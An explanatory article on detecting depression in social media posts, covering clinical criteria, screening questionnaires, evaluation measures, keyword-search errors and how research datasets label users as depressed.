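# Detecting signs of depression in social media posts: keyword methods, classifiers, reliability and privacy

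## What depression detection tries to measure

Depression detection on social media is the attempt to identify posts that show signs of depression, or users who are depressed, from what people post publicly. Computer scientists began publishing on it in 2013, most often using posts from Twitter. The simplest methods search for words and hashtags. Others use classifiers, programs that learn from examples already marked "depressed" or "not depressed", and the newest use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The output is usually a flag that marks a post or user as probably depressed.

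Clinicians, survey designers and computer scientists don't all mean the same thing by "depressed", so whether a flag is correct depends on the definition.

### The clinical definition

Clinicians in the United States work from the DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. SAMHSA's *Impact of the DSM-IV to DSM-5 Changes on the National Survey* (2016), from the US government's Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, lists its nine symptoms of a major depressive episode:

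- low mood
- loss of interest or pleasure in almost all activities
- a marked change in weight or appetite
- sleeping too little or too much
- agitation or slowness that other people can observe
- tiredness or low energy
- a sense of worthlessness, or excessive guilt
- trouble thinking, concentrating or deciding
- recurrent thoughts of death or suicide

A person needs at least five of these symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest. Apart from the weight change and the thoughts of death, each must last most of the day, every day, for at least two consecutive weeks. Together they must cause significant distress or impair the person's work, social life or another important area. The clinician must also rule out other explanations, such as a medication, a thyroid problem, a psychotic disorder or a history of mania.

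Having depressive symptoms, such as low mood or poor sleep, is different from having the disorder. Many people have one or two symptoms and no diagnosis. The five-of-nine rule also means that two people can both qualify with only one symptom in common, which makes it hard to say how depression typically appears in language. *Depression*, a leaflet from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), adds that men may seem angry or irritable instead of sad, and that older adults may report a lack of emotion more than a low mood.

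### Interviews and questionnaires

Clinicians diagnose depression by talking with the person. According to NIMH, they may ask when the symptoms began, how long they have lasted, how often they occur and whether they keep the person from usual activities. They can also use a physical exam and lab tests to rule out other causes. Researchers need a more uniform method, such as a semistructured or fully structured interview. In a semistructured interview, a trained clinician follows a set guide but uses judgement to stay as close as possible to a real diagnosis. A fully structured interview requires no clinical judgement, so a layperson can ask the questions.

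Interviews take time, so most large studies use questionnaires. The PHQ-9 has nine questions, one for each DSM symptom. Respondents rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), which gives a total between 0 and 27. Totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 mark the start of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression.

In *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) compared the nine-question questionnaire with telephone interviews of 580 primary care patients, conducted by mental health professionals who did not know the scores. A cut-off of 10 correctly classified 88% of the patients with major depression and 88% of those without it. But of the 103 patients who scored 10 or more, only 36 had major depression; another 34 had a milder depressive disorder, and 33 had no depressive disorder.

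Later work mostly supports the accuracy figures. Negeri, Levis and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression*, pooled data on 44,503 people from 100 studies. Both figures were 85% at the same cut-off in the studies that used semistructured interviews, but the PHQ-9 detected a clearly smaller share of cases when compared with fully structured interviews. The measured accuracy of even a well-tested questionnaire therefore depends on which interview is used as the standard.

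PHQ-9 questionnaire scores are also a poor way to count cases of depression. In *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020) compared the scores with semistructured clinical interviews in 9,242 people from 44 studies. They found that 24.6% of participants scored 10 or more, the cutoff for depression, but only 12.1% were classified as depressed by the interview.

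Two older questionnaires also appear in social media research. One is the Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale, which Radloff (1977) introduced in *The CES-D Scale* for research in the general population. It has 20 statements about the past week, such as "My sleep was restless" and "People were unfriendly", and total scores range from 0 to 60. An archived review of the scale, *Center for Epidemiologic Studies Depression Scale (CES-D)*, last updated in 2006, calls its traditional cut-offs arbitrary and advises against using it for diagnosis. The review's figures support this, since a cut-off of 16 caught every current case of major depression among older adults in one Dutch study but missed 36% of cases in a community sample in New Haven.

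The Beck Depression Inventory, from 1961, has 21 questions. Respondents answer each by choosing from a set of statements of increasing intensity. One set, quoted in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Beck Depression Inventory*, starts with "I do not feel sad". The original covers the past week, while the current version, the BDI-II, covers two weeks to match the DSM. A person who had a terrible week after a good one could count as depressed on the original but not on the BDI-II.

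### What a detector has to work with

A detector can use this information only if someone posts it. *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reviewed 75 studies from 2013 to 2018, about half of them on depression. Sixty-eight of the studies used language features, such as word choice or post length. Thirty-five used activity, such as how often and at what hours a person posts, and 31 used interactions with others.

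Social media posts are traces of behaviour that people chose to make public, and they are ambiguous in ways that a clinician could clear up with one question. A run of posts at 4 a.m. might come from insomnia, a night shift or a new baby, and it doesn't show whether the person is still managing at work. A lack of posts about symptoms isn't evidence of health either. Mowery, Smith and colleagues (2017) point out in *Understanding Depressive Symptoms and Psychosocial Stressors on Twitter* that privacy worries and stigma may keep some people from discussing symptoms on Twitter.

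Studies in this field go after three different targets, and it is easy to slide from one to another: a post that mentions depression, a post that expresses a symptom, and a person who has the disorder. Take an invented post:

> Awake at 4 again, third night running. Too tired to care about anything.

The post doesn't mention depression, so a search for that word would miss it. It does express depressive symptoms: poor sleep, tiredness and arguably loss of interest. Nobody can tell from the post whether its author has major depression. Three nights is well short of the two weeks required for a diagnosis, and the cause might be a noisy neighbour. But the author might also be two months into a severe episode of which this post is the only public sign.

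A post can also contain words related to depression without expressing a symptom. Mowery and colleagues collected tweets containing such words and had trained annotators read them. About 72% expressed no depressive symptom; one example is a warning about "a new economic depression". The tweets look like even weaker evidence of a disorder, since fewer than 2% fell into more than one of the study's categories, which covered both symptoms and life stresses like losing a job. A diagnosis requires five symptoms, so a single short post will almost never contain enough to support one.

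Post-level detection means deciding whether a single post expresses depressive symptoms, while user-level detection means deciding from a person's posting history whether that person is depressed. A history can give some evidence of duration, since low mood can recur across weeks of posts. Chancellor and De Choudhury counted 47 studies that made predictions about users and 25 that worked from posts, either individually or in groups. They note that the second group still inferred the state of the account's owner, which treats a symptom as if it were a disorder.

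To train or test a detector, researchers also need the right answers. The answer attached to a post or user, "depressed" or "not depressed", is its label. For user-level detection, labels come in two broad kinds:

- A **proxy label** comes from online behaviour, with no clinical assessment. The user may belong to a depression forum, or may have written "I was diagnosed with depression" (a self-disclosure).
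- A **validated label** comes from a tested questionnaire, a clinical interview or a medical record.

Validation is a matter of degree, as the PHQ-9's record shows, but questionnaires have known error rates against interviews, which forum membership usually lacks. Chancellor and De Choudhury found that 33 of the 75 studies accepted their initial proxy without verifying it. They also found no study that had tested how well the clinical questionnaires apply to social media data.

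### Why people want detection

One argument for detecting depression is that many people who have it go without care. *Depression*, a World Health Organization (WHO) fact page, reports that 280 million people had depression in 2019, including 5% of all adults. WHO estimates that only 9% of people with depression worldwide receive minimally adequate treatment. Treatment is more common in rich countries, but many people there still go without it. In the 2025 US National Survey on Drug Use and Health, SAMHSA (2026) found that 57.7% of adolescents with a major depressive episode in the past year had received any mental health treatment, while more than 1.5 million had not.

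Finding people is only part of that problem. In the same survey, among people who felt they needed mental health treatment but did not get it, 72.9% thought they should have handled things on their own, 61.4% thought treatment would cost too much, and 44.9% did not know how or where to get it. These people already knew something was wrong. A flag might lead some of them to a service, but it would not reduce the cost of treatment.

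The other argument is about measurement, since national surveys are what Mowery and colleagues call "episodic and expensive". The US survey, for example, collects responses from more than 60,000 people. Its 2025 results appeared in July 2026, the earliest release in the survey's history, and SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* schedules the matching state figures for early 2027. SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) explains that the survey also leaves out homeless people who are not in shelters, active-duty troops, and residents of jails, nursing homes and mental hospitals. Social media posts arrive by the minute and cost little to collect, but they also leave people out, since only 23% of US adults used Twitter in 2015.

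These two arguments correspond to two uses, for which different errors are acceptable. One is estimating how common depression is in a population, or whether it is rising. False alarms and missed cases can partly cancel out in these estimates, and a constant bias may do little harm if the aim is to follow a trend. The other use is flagging individuals so that a platform, a charity or a clinician can respond. Errors don't cancel out in this case, because each one concerns a particular person.

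### How to read the scores

Suppose a detector scores 100 posts as high, middle or low and flags the high ones. Human readers have labelled 20 of the posts as expressing a depressive symptom.

| Detector's score | Symptom | No symptom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (flagged) | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Middle | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Low | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The "symptom" and "no symptom" columns come from the labels, so every measure below inherits whatever is wrong with the labels.

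**Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of symptom posts that the detector flags (15 of 20, or 75%). **Specificity** is the share of posts without a symptom that it does not flag (70 of 80, or 87.5%). In user-level detection, the same measures apply to people with and without depression. **Precision**, also called positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct (15 of 25, or 60%). It depends heavily on how common the condition is among the posts or people scanned.

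The detector flags 25 posts when the true number is 20. That is not a bad estimate of the rate, but 10 of the 25 flags are wrong, which is a problem for someone who has to act on each one.

Accuracy, the share of all posts the detector gets right, is 85% here, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 80%. Many studies therefore report **F1**, which combines precision and sensitivity into one number between 0 and 1. F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by that same figure plus the false flags and the misses. Here that is 30 ÷ (30 + 10 + 5), or 0.67. F1 is high only if precision and sensitivity are both high. It ignores the 70 posts that the detector correctly left unflagged.

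These figures all depend on the threshold. If the detector also flagged the middle scores, sensitivity would rise to 95%, but specificity would drop to 62.5% and precision to 39%. The **AUC** (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen symptom post scores higher than a randomly chosen post without one, with ties counting as half. The table has 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. The symptom post scores higher in 1,250 of them and ties in 280, so the AUC is 1,390 ÷ 1,600, or 0.87. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The PHQ-9 reached 0.95 against the interviews in the study by Kroenke and colleagues.

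Some studies predict a number, such as a person's PHQ-9 total, instead of a yes or no. They usually report the **correlation r** between predicted and actual scores, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. r also works for yes-or-no data. The correlation between flag and label in the table is (15 × 70 − 10 × 5) ÷ √(25 × 75 × 20 × 80), or 0.58. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for, about a third here.

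## Keyword and hashtag studies: what the searches bring back

A keyword detector searches public posts for terms like "hopeless" or "#depression" and treats each match as a possible sign of depression. Researchers with more advanced methods often start the same way, because a platform may offer no other way to find posts. Mowery and colleagues point out that Twitter's data service could only find relevant tweets by keyword. A classifier trained on those tweets learns nothing from tweets the keywords missed.

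### Building a search

Keyword studies start with choosing search terms. Mowery and colleagues took words such as "crushed", "grief" and "unhappy" from the "sad" category of LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), software that counts words in set categories. A clinical psychologist on the team added others that might point to a particular symptom, such as "insomnia" for disturbed sleep. The final list of 110 keywords paired "tired" with fatigue and "burden" with worthlessness or guilt. It also included words like "fired" because the team was looking for life stresses as well. Loss of interest, one of the two core symptoms of depression, had no keyword. There may be no good keyword for it, since people lose interest in different things and seldom say so in a set phrase.

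Many entries on such a list are stems followed by an asterisk, which stands for any ending, so "depress\*" matches "depressed", "depressing" and "depression". Stems save typing but also match unrelated words. On this list, "die\*" matches "diet" and "diesel", and "grave\*" matches "gravel". Whole words can miss variant spellings, as when "tired" doesn't match "tiredddd". Researchers can also combine terms. In *Towards Preemptive Detection of Depression and Anxiety in Twitter*, Owen, Camacho-Collados and Espinosa-Anke (2020) looked for people who might be ill but had no diagnosis yet. They searched for tweets containing "depress", "anxie" or "anxio" and dropped any that also contained "diagnos", which left 89,192 tweets.

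It helps to test search terms before collecting data. For *Portrayals of Depression on TikTok*, Rainer, van der Wal and Beyens (2026) looked at the first 20 to 30 videos for each candidate term. "Depression" and "depressed" mostly brought up clips that conveyed a mood, often through music, without naming a symptom, so they chose phrases like "depression symptoms" and "signs of depression". They used search phrases instead of hashtags because creators often add hashtags to reach more viewers or signal that they belong to a community, while a search phrase is closer to what someone looking for information would type. They still had to discard 180 of about 360 unique English-language videos because these showed no symptom or dealt with another condition or a specific subtype, such as postpartum depression. Their standard wasn't strict, since they could keep a video that only described someone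 else's symptoms.

Most studies then filter the results. Lachmar, Wittenborn and colleagues (2017), in *#MyDepressionLooksLike*, collected 3,225 original tweets with that hashtag in May 2016. They removed public service announcements, spam and anything with a link to a picture or video, which left 1,978. Some of the pictures were probably sincere answers to the hashtag, so the filter probably removed some relevant tweets too.

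The last step is counting, and the result can vary greatly with the unit counted. According to *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions*, the stem "depress" appeared on only about 2% of the days on which participants tweeted, but 44% of participants had used it at least once.

### What annotators found in 9,300 tweets

Researchers have to read the matching posts to find out how well a keyword list works. For each day of March 2013, Mowery and colleagues randomly selected 300 tweets that contained at least one of their keywords, 9,300 in all. Three annotators, two of them psychology graduate researchers, sorted the tweets into nine categories of depressive symptoms and twelve of life stresses. The team based the categories on two editions of the DSM and several questionnaires, including the PHQ-9, then added "weather" and "media" to the stresses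 because both came up often.

The annotators made 9,473 annotations, since a tweet could fall into more than one category. Of these, 72.09% were for no evidence of depression, 9.71% for a life stress and only 18.20% for a depressive symptom, so the search found symptoms less than one time in five.

The team also calculated the precision of each keyword, counting a match as correct if the tweet expressed either a symptom or a stress. They did the same for a second set of tweets, from 100 users who had publicly said they had been diagnosed with depression.

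| Precision of the keyword | Share of matches in the random tweets | Share of matches among users with a stated diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 0–19% | 45.3% | 5.4% |
| 20–39% | 35.5% | 14.1% |
| 40–59% | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| 60–79% | 8.2% | 47.3% |
| 80–100% | 0.1% | 22.8% |

In the random tweets, about 81% of matches came from keywords with a precision under 40%. Only "inferior", "dishearten" and "restless" reached 80% precision, and together they produced just 13 of the 9,549 matches. Restricting the list to these three words would therefore remove almost all the matches.

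The keywords did much better among users with a stated diagnosis, where 70% of matches came from keywords with a precision of 60% or more. Mowery and colleagues suggest that the stated diagnosis supplies context that makes the words less ambiguous. A simpler explanation is that about a quarter of all the tweets in this second set expressed a symptom or a stress, with or without a keyword. That is surely far more than on Twitter as a whole, and it alone would raise precision. The sample is also small, with 241 matches spread over 35 keywords, and a single annotator judged them all, presumably knowing about the diagnoses.

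Annotators agreed more on some categories than on others. When pairs of annotators independently read the same 300 tweets, their F1 agreement scores for "no evidence of depression" were between 86% and 89%. For depressed mood, the most common symptom, the scores ranged from 38% to 60%. For disturbed sleep, the three pairs scored 100%, 50% and 0%, a spread probably due to the small number of cases. The finding that most matches were irrelevant therefore looks reliable, but the counts for individual symptoms are much less so.

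### How the choice of words changes the result

A year earlier, Cavazos-Rehg and colleagues had reported a very different result in *A content analysis of depression-related Tweets* (2016). They coded 2,000 random tweets from April and May 2014 that contained "depressed" or "depression", with or without a hashtag. After accounting for trivial mentions, they found that two-thirds of the tweets expressed a DSM-5 symptom or thoughts consistent with a struggle with depression.

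Most of the gap probably comes from the search terms. People who type "depression" are usually talking about mental health in some way, but the longer list included "tired", "lost", "broke" and "kill", which people usually use when talking about other things.

The standard was looser too, since "thoughts consistent with a struggle" covers more than a symptom category does. Only 32% of the tweets disclosed feelings of depression. The largest group, at 40%, were supportive or helpful tweets about depression. A charity wanting to join conversations about depression could use these results, but anyone using the search to find people in trouble would still be wrong about most of the people who posted.

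Owen and colleagues used similarly narrow terms, and their result fell in between. Their annotators read 1,050 of the tweets and judged that 548 (52%) were by someone who appeared to have depression or anxiety. Their instructions were to count ambiguous tweets, such as "Depression is not taken serious enough", as positive, so a stricter rule would have given a lower figure. The mix also varies by platform. *Characterizing Depression Issues on Sina Weibo* (Tian, Batterham and colleagues, 2018) coded 1,000 depression-related posts from the Chinese network and found that disclosure, not support, was the most common theme.

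### Where the false matches come from

Some false matches use the word "depression" in another sense. *Semi-Supervised Approach to Monitoring Clinical Depressive Symptoms in Social Media* (2017) lists "economic depression", "great depression" and "tropical depression". These are the easiest to remove, since a program can exclude the phrases.

Exaggeration is harder to detect with keywords. Owen and colleagues gave annotators "Nothing gives me anxiety more than the tills at Aldi" as an example to label negative, and a tweet about feeling sick from "such bad anxiety" as an example to label positive. A keyword search can't distinguish the two because both contain "anxiety".

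A joking post may or may not refer to real depression. The same team's annotators labelled "got a yellow phone case hoping it will cure my depression" as positive. *Figurative Usage Detection of Symptom Words to Improve Personal Health Mention Detection* (2019) includes a similar example, a tweet by someone "trying to overcome depression" who needs reasons to leave the house and signs off with "lol". The writer is joking but uses "depression" literally. A filter that removed humour would remove posts like these.

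Negation and tense also cause problems. "Counselling fixed my depression", another of the guideline examples, describes a past illness. An invented post such as "I'm not depressed, just tired" would match the 110-word list twice.

People also write about other people's depression or anxiety, as in "@user I wish you all the best in beating your anxiety". Keeping only posts about the writer removes fewer false matches than one might hope. *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used 3,132 tweets that experts had confidently labelled, half as depressed and half as not depressed. About 22% of the tweets labelled "not depressed" contained some form of "depress", and in roughly two-thirds of those the writer was describing their own state of mind.

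Song lyrics and reactions to films also cause errors, because a program will treat a quoted line as the poster's own words. But posters sometimes choose a line because it describes how they feel. *Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content on TikTok* describes creators who adapted song lyrics to express frustration that their suicidal thoughts wouldn't go away. It also describes videos mourning people who died by suicide, which would match many of the same keywords.

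Hashtag searches can return many posts from awareness campaigns. In *The Tone of Awareness*, Ferraz de Arruda, Teixeira and colleagues (2026) collected 28,341 TikTok videos from around Mental Health Awareness Month in 2023 and 2024, using 14 terms such as "depression", "burnout" and "mentalhealthmatters". The results included personal disclosures, self-care advice, videos about clinical conditions and campaign material.

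Removing the campaign material still leaves tweets without symptoms. *A comprehensive empirical analysis on cross-domain semantic enrichment* (2021) describes a dataset that Jamil and colleagues built from the Twitter campaign #BellLetsTalk2015. They removed tweets about the campaign, awareness and fundraising, and picked 30 users who had disclosed their own depression and 30 who had not. They also removed neutral tweets, and counted a tweet as depressive if either of two annotators thought it was. Even then, only 706 (8%) of the 8,753 tweets they labelled in the final round were depressive.

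Replacing the keyword list with a language model doesn't by itself remove these errors, even though language models can take context into account. Rizwan, Nabergoj and Demšar (2026), in *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users*, screened 1.28 million tweets from people who had reported a diagnosis of ADHD or autism. Their baseline system used one language model to filter tweets for relevance and another to identify the symptom. The filter passed almost every tweet, and precision was 9–13%. They then replaced the filter, added a large language model instructed to reject idioms, reactions to entertainment and statements about other people, and raised the thresholds for accepting a symptom. Precision rose to 48–59%.

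Human readers make the same mistakes. Rizwan labelled 150 of the tweets by hand and at first marked many as symptomatic because of their emotional tone or topic. Rizwan later reviewed 71 disagreements with a language model's labels and chose the model's label in 47.

### What the searches miss

A search also misses posts, and these are much harder to count. Posts that describe symptoms without naming depression, like the invented one about being awake at 4 a.m., are common. Of the tweets labelled "depressed" that Shao and colleagues examined, 27% did not contain that word or any related form. The language models they tested were biased towards "not depressed" when the word was missing.

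The second set of tweets from Mowery and colleagues gives another rough check, because the annotator read those tweets whether or not they contained a keyword. Of 1,019 tweets, 258 expressed a symptom or a stress. Even if every keyword had the highest precision its band in the table allows, at most 177 of the 258 could have contained one, so at least 81, nearly a third, contained none.

Researchers can't work out a search's sensitivity, the share of all symptom posts that it finds, from the matches alone. Suppose a search of a million posts returns 10,000, of which 2,800 express a symptom. Its precision is 28%, whatever the other 990,000 posts contain. If those include another 700 symptom posts, the search has a sensitivity of 80%. If they include 25,200, its sensitivity is 10%.

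Reading a sample of the posts that did not match would show how many symptom posts a search missed. This is tedious, since 1,000 of them would contain about 25 symptom posts if the search missed many, and probably one or none if it missed few. Rizwan and colleagues included tweets that their filters had rejected and weighted them to represent all the rejected tweets. They estimated a sensitivity of 64% in one sample and 82% in another, but the 95% confidence interval for the lower figure ran from 32% to 100%.

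Other teams have skipped this step. To make their training data more realistic, Owen and colleagues added 3,600 random tweets that contained none of their search stems and labelled them all negative without reading them. Any of these tweets that described depression in other words would have trained the classifier to ignore similar posts. Their test set couldn't reveal the problem because every tweet in it came from the keyword search. In *A comparative analysis of machine learning, deep learning, and ensemble learning models*, a study of suicidal posts, the annotators considered meaning as well as keywords, but the researchers did not record how many suicidal posts contained none of the keywords.

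Some people avoid the obvious words on purpose. *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs*, a systematic review, reports that when Instagram blocked searches for #selfharm, users switched to tags like #selfharmmm, #blithe and #ehtilb ("blithe" backwards). Moreno and colleagues, who studied these tags, found that the number of search results grew substantially over 150 days. Egypt Independent reported that some users turned to first names, with #Deb standing for depression and #Annie for anxiety. Adding #Deb to a keyword list would find some of these posts, but also many unrelated posts about people named Deb.

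Most of the evidence on coded language concerns self-harm and eating disorders, so it isn't clear how often people disguise ordinary posts about depression. In self-harm communities, the coded language goes well beyond altered spellings. *Digital mental health and hidden support*, a study of such communities on TikTok, found that 82.2% of post titles did not mention mental illness. Some users called their scars "tiger stripes".

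Posts can also be missing from the data before researchers apply any keywords. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues cite an audit in which TikTok's research service failed to return data for about one video in eight. Keyword searches also can't find people who are depressed but don't post about it, or don't post at all.

### Counting kinds of words

Researchers can also measure how someone writes in general instead of interpreting each post. The program LIWC does this by calculating the percentage of a text's words that belong to each of its categories. If a person's posts total 200 words and 12 of them are "I", "me" or "my", the score for first-person singular pronouns is 6%. Because the program only counts words, it is fast and easy to check, but a simple count treats "happy" in "not happy" as a positive word.

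The best-known marker of this kind is the use of "I"-words, which psychologists often interpret as a sign of self-focus or rumination. It is only weakly linked to depression. Tackman and colleagues (2019), in *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language*, pooled data on 4,754 people from six laboratories in two countries and found a correlation of 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13). "I"-word use therefore accounts for 1% of the variation in depression. If half of a group were depressed, and "I"-word use followed a bell curve in each half, this correlation would mean an AUC of about 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

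Frequent use of "I" isn't specific to depression either. Tackman and colleagues found much the same pattern for negative emotionality, a general tendency towards distress. The link between depression and "I"-words shrank substantially when they controlled for negative emotionality, but the link with negative emotionality remained when they controlled for depression. Frequent use of "I" is therefore better read as a weak sign that someone is prone to distress. The link also disappeared when people were writing or talking about impersonal subjects.

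Counts of emotion words don't reliably work better, even though they seem a more direct measure. *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics* compared Twitter users' PHQ-9 scores with the words in their updates, and found that the average share of negative emotion words was not significantly related to the scores. Users whose share varied more from one update to the next tended to have lower depression scores. The sample was small, so this needs repeating, but it shows how an average over months of posts can hide a pattern.

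Findings from English word counts don't always hold in other languages. In *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), students recalled good and bad memories. Those with depressive symptoms used more negative words in both tasks, but more "I"-words only when recalling bad memories. *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents*, a Turkish study based on sentence completion, found no relation between "I"-words and depression scores. Turkish speakers usually leave out the word for "I" because the verb ending already shows who is speaking, so a program that counts only the separate word will miss most self-references.

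## How posts and users come to be labelled "depressed"

A classifier derives its rule from examples, unlike a word count, which applies a rule that someone wrote in advance. Researchers therefore first need labelled posts or users. During training, the program compares its predictions with the labels and adjusts the weight it gives to each word or habit until the two agree as often as possible. The researchers then test it on labelled examples that they held back from training.

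The program learns who is depressed only from the labels. Random mistakes in the labels make it learn less well and lower its measured score. A consistent mistake may not lower the score, so it can go unnoticed. For example, if every user labelled "depressed" came from a support forum and every other user came from a forum about cars, a classifier that had only learned to spot talk about cars would easily pass the test.

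### Which labels researchers use

Tang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Wild*, sorted 67 studies from 2022 to early 2025 by the source of their labels:

- human annotation: 76.5%
- questionnaires such as the PHQ-9 or CES-D: 10.3%
- clinicians' assessments or medical records: 7.4%
- self-disclosure: 5.9%

Validated labels therefore made up less than a fifth of the total. "Human annotation" here includes partly automated mood tags and Reddit "flair", the short tags that appear beside posts or usernames, as well as labels from people reading posts.

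Di Cara, Maggio and colleagues (2023), in *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, reviewed 119 Twitter datasets covering depression, suicidality and other conditions. The labels came from keywords in 51 datasets and from self-disclosure in 29. Only 16 had labels from outside the tweets, and four of those relied on news or family reports of suicides. The labels in another 14 were not explained well enough to classify.

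Self-disclosure probably looks rarer in the newer review partly because of how the reviewers defined their categories. Researchers often search for disclosures and then have people check them, which could count as either self-disclosure or annotation. Also, 79.1% of the studies Tang and colleagues reviewed worked with single posts, whereas researchers use disclosures to label people.

### From a search phrase to a list of users

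Yates, Cohan and Goharian (2017), in *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums*, describe how they built a large self-disclosure dataset called RSDD (Reddit Self-reported Depression Diagnosis):

1. They searched Reddit posts from January 2006 to October 2016 for phrases such as "I was just diagnosed with depression".
2. They dropped users who had written fewer than 100 posts before the matching one.
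3. Three people without clinical training read each remaining match. The most common false matches were hypotheticals ("if I was diagnosed with depression"), negations and quotations of someone else. Users stayed in if at least two readers accepted the claim.
4. For comparison, the team looked for users who had never posted in a subreddit (a Reddit forum) related to mental health and had never used a term related to depression or mental health.
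5. They deleted every post by a diagnosed user that appeared in a mental health subreddit or contained a depression term. This removed the diagnosis posts themselves, which would have given the answer away.
6. They matched each diagnosed user with up to 12 comparison users who had similar interests and wrote a similar number of posts.

To compare interests, the team calculated what share of each user's posts went to each subreddit, then measured the Hellinger distance between pairs of users. This means taking the square root of every share, subtracting one user's roots from the other's, squaring the differences, adding them up, halving the total and taking the square root. The distance is 0 for users with identical shares and 1 for users with no subreddit in common. If one user writes 64% of their posts in a gaming subreddit and 36% in a cooking subreddit, and another does the reverse, the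 distance is 0.2.

The finished dataset has 9,210 diagnosed users and 107,274 comparison users, averaging 969 posts each. Matching makes a shortcut like the car forum much less useful. Deleting the posts about mental health makes the task harder than it would be for a platform, which could read them. But excluding anyone who has ever mentioned mental health from the comparison group makes the task easier, because a classifier tested on RSDD never has to distinguish a depressed user from a psychiatric nurse or worried parent who posts about it.

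This method takes little labour, since a program does the searching and people only read short matches. It leaves out people without a diagnosis and people who keep theirs private. Yates and colleagues note that they could not verify whether the users were telling the truth. Minimum-activity rules can exclude a large number of people who seldom post. *Semi-Supervised Approach to Monitoring Clinical Depressive Symptoms in Social Media* started with about 47,000 Twitter users, 45,000 of whom had depression terms in their profiles. Only 7,046 remained after the researchers required at least 100 tweets.

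Many teams check less carefully than Yates and colleagues did. In 13 of the 29 self-disclosure datasets that Di Cara and colleagues reviewed, nobody checked whether the matching posts were genuine disclosures.

### Choosing the comparison users

The choice of people labelled "not depressed" matters as much as the choice of those labelled "depressed", because a classifier learns whatever separates the two groups. Of the 75 studies that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed, 23 chose comparison users at random and 22 chose users who had not disclosed a condition. Only eight matched comparison users to the depressed group on traits such as age, gender or activity. Some of the Twitter datasets drew their comparison group from searches for "the" or "today is my birthday".

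In the review by Di Cara and colleagues, the most often reused dataset came from *Depression Detection via Harvesting Social Media* (2017). Its 1,402 depressed users had each posted a phrase such as "I've been diagnosed depression", and the researchers collected a month of tweets around that post. The comparison users had never posted anything containing "depress". If researchers leave the disclosures in the training data, a classifier can score perfectly by looking for "depress". Di Cara and colleagues found that researchers who used keywords or phrases to find users often did not make clear whether they had removed those terms before training.

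Another problem is that the depressed users' tweets come from 2009 to 2016, while all the comparison tweets come from December 2016. A classifier could score well by recognising mentions of Christmas or that month's news instead of signs of depression. Not every model trained on the data necessarily does this, but a high score can't rule it out.

Random selection has the opposite problem, since some people in the comparison group will be depressed. In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) found strong evidence of depression in 3 of 83 comparison users (about 4%) in a widely used Twitter dataset from a 2015 workshop. They also found an unusual number of daily horoscopes in the comparison group, and many fan accounts for celebrities such as Harry Styles and Demi Lovato in the depression group. The fan accounts may have been included because people were discussing young celebrities' mental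 health at the time, but being a fan isn't evidence of depression.

### How long a disclosure stays relevant

Depression often comes in episodes, so a diagnosis from 2014 may be a poor guide to a person's posts in 2019. To test this, Harrigian and Dredze went back to users in the 2015 dataset who had disclosed a depression diagnosis more than five years earlier. For each three-year period, an annotator read up to 30 tweets per person and judged whether the tweets showed at least some evidence of depression.

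| Period | Disclosers with evidence | Comparison users with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 164 of 215 (76%) | 15 of 83 (18%) |
| 2015–2018 | 49 of 107 (46%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| 2018–2021 | 31 of 79 (39%) | 5 of 40 (13%) |

The first drop probably overstates the change, because the annotator automatically counted an explicit disclosure as strong evidence and the original disclosures all date from the first period. The judgements were also uncertain, with only fair to moderate agreement when two other people read a subsample. Someone may also stop tweeting about depression without recovering. Still, most of the disclosers whose later tweets the annotator read showed no evidence of depression in those tweets, so labelling all their later posts "depressed" would add many errors.

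Oddly, classifiers got only slightly worse at telling the two groups apart, with an AUC of 0.71 when trained and tested on the first period and 0.68 on the last. Harrigian and Dredze suspect that the classifiers were partly recognising lasting traits of people who disclose. Many of these users also tweeted openly about sex, family conflict or drug use. A detector that relies on this openness would miss depressed people who are more private.

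Harrigian and Dredze recommend recording when each diagnosis was made. Collecting posts from only a short period also helps, and *A Multimodal Framework for Depression Detection during Covid-19 via Harvesting Social Media* (2025) still uses a month of posts around the disclosure. But someone who tweets "I was diagnosed with depression" may have been diagnosed before the date of the tweet.

### Support forum membership

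Labelling everyone who posts in a depression forum as depressed takes even less work than searching for disclosures. Of the studies that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed, 25 used membership of a community or connections to particular accounts as a sign of a mental health condition. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (2022) describes one such dataset, in which the depressed users came from the subreddit r/depression and the comparison users came from r/AskReddit, a forum for general questions.

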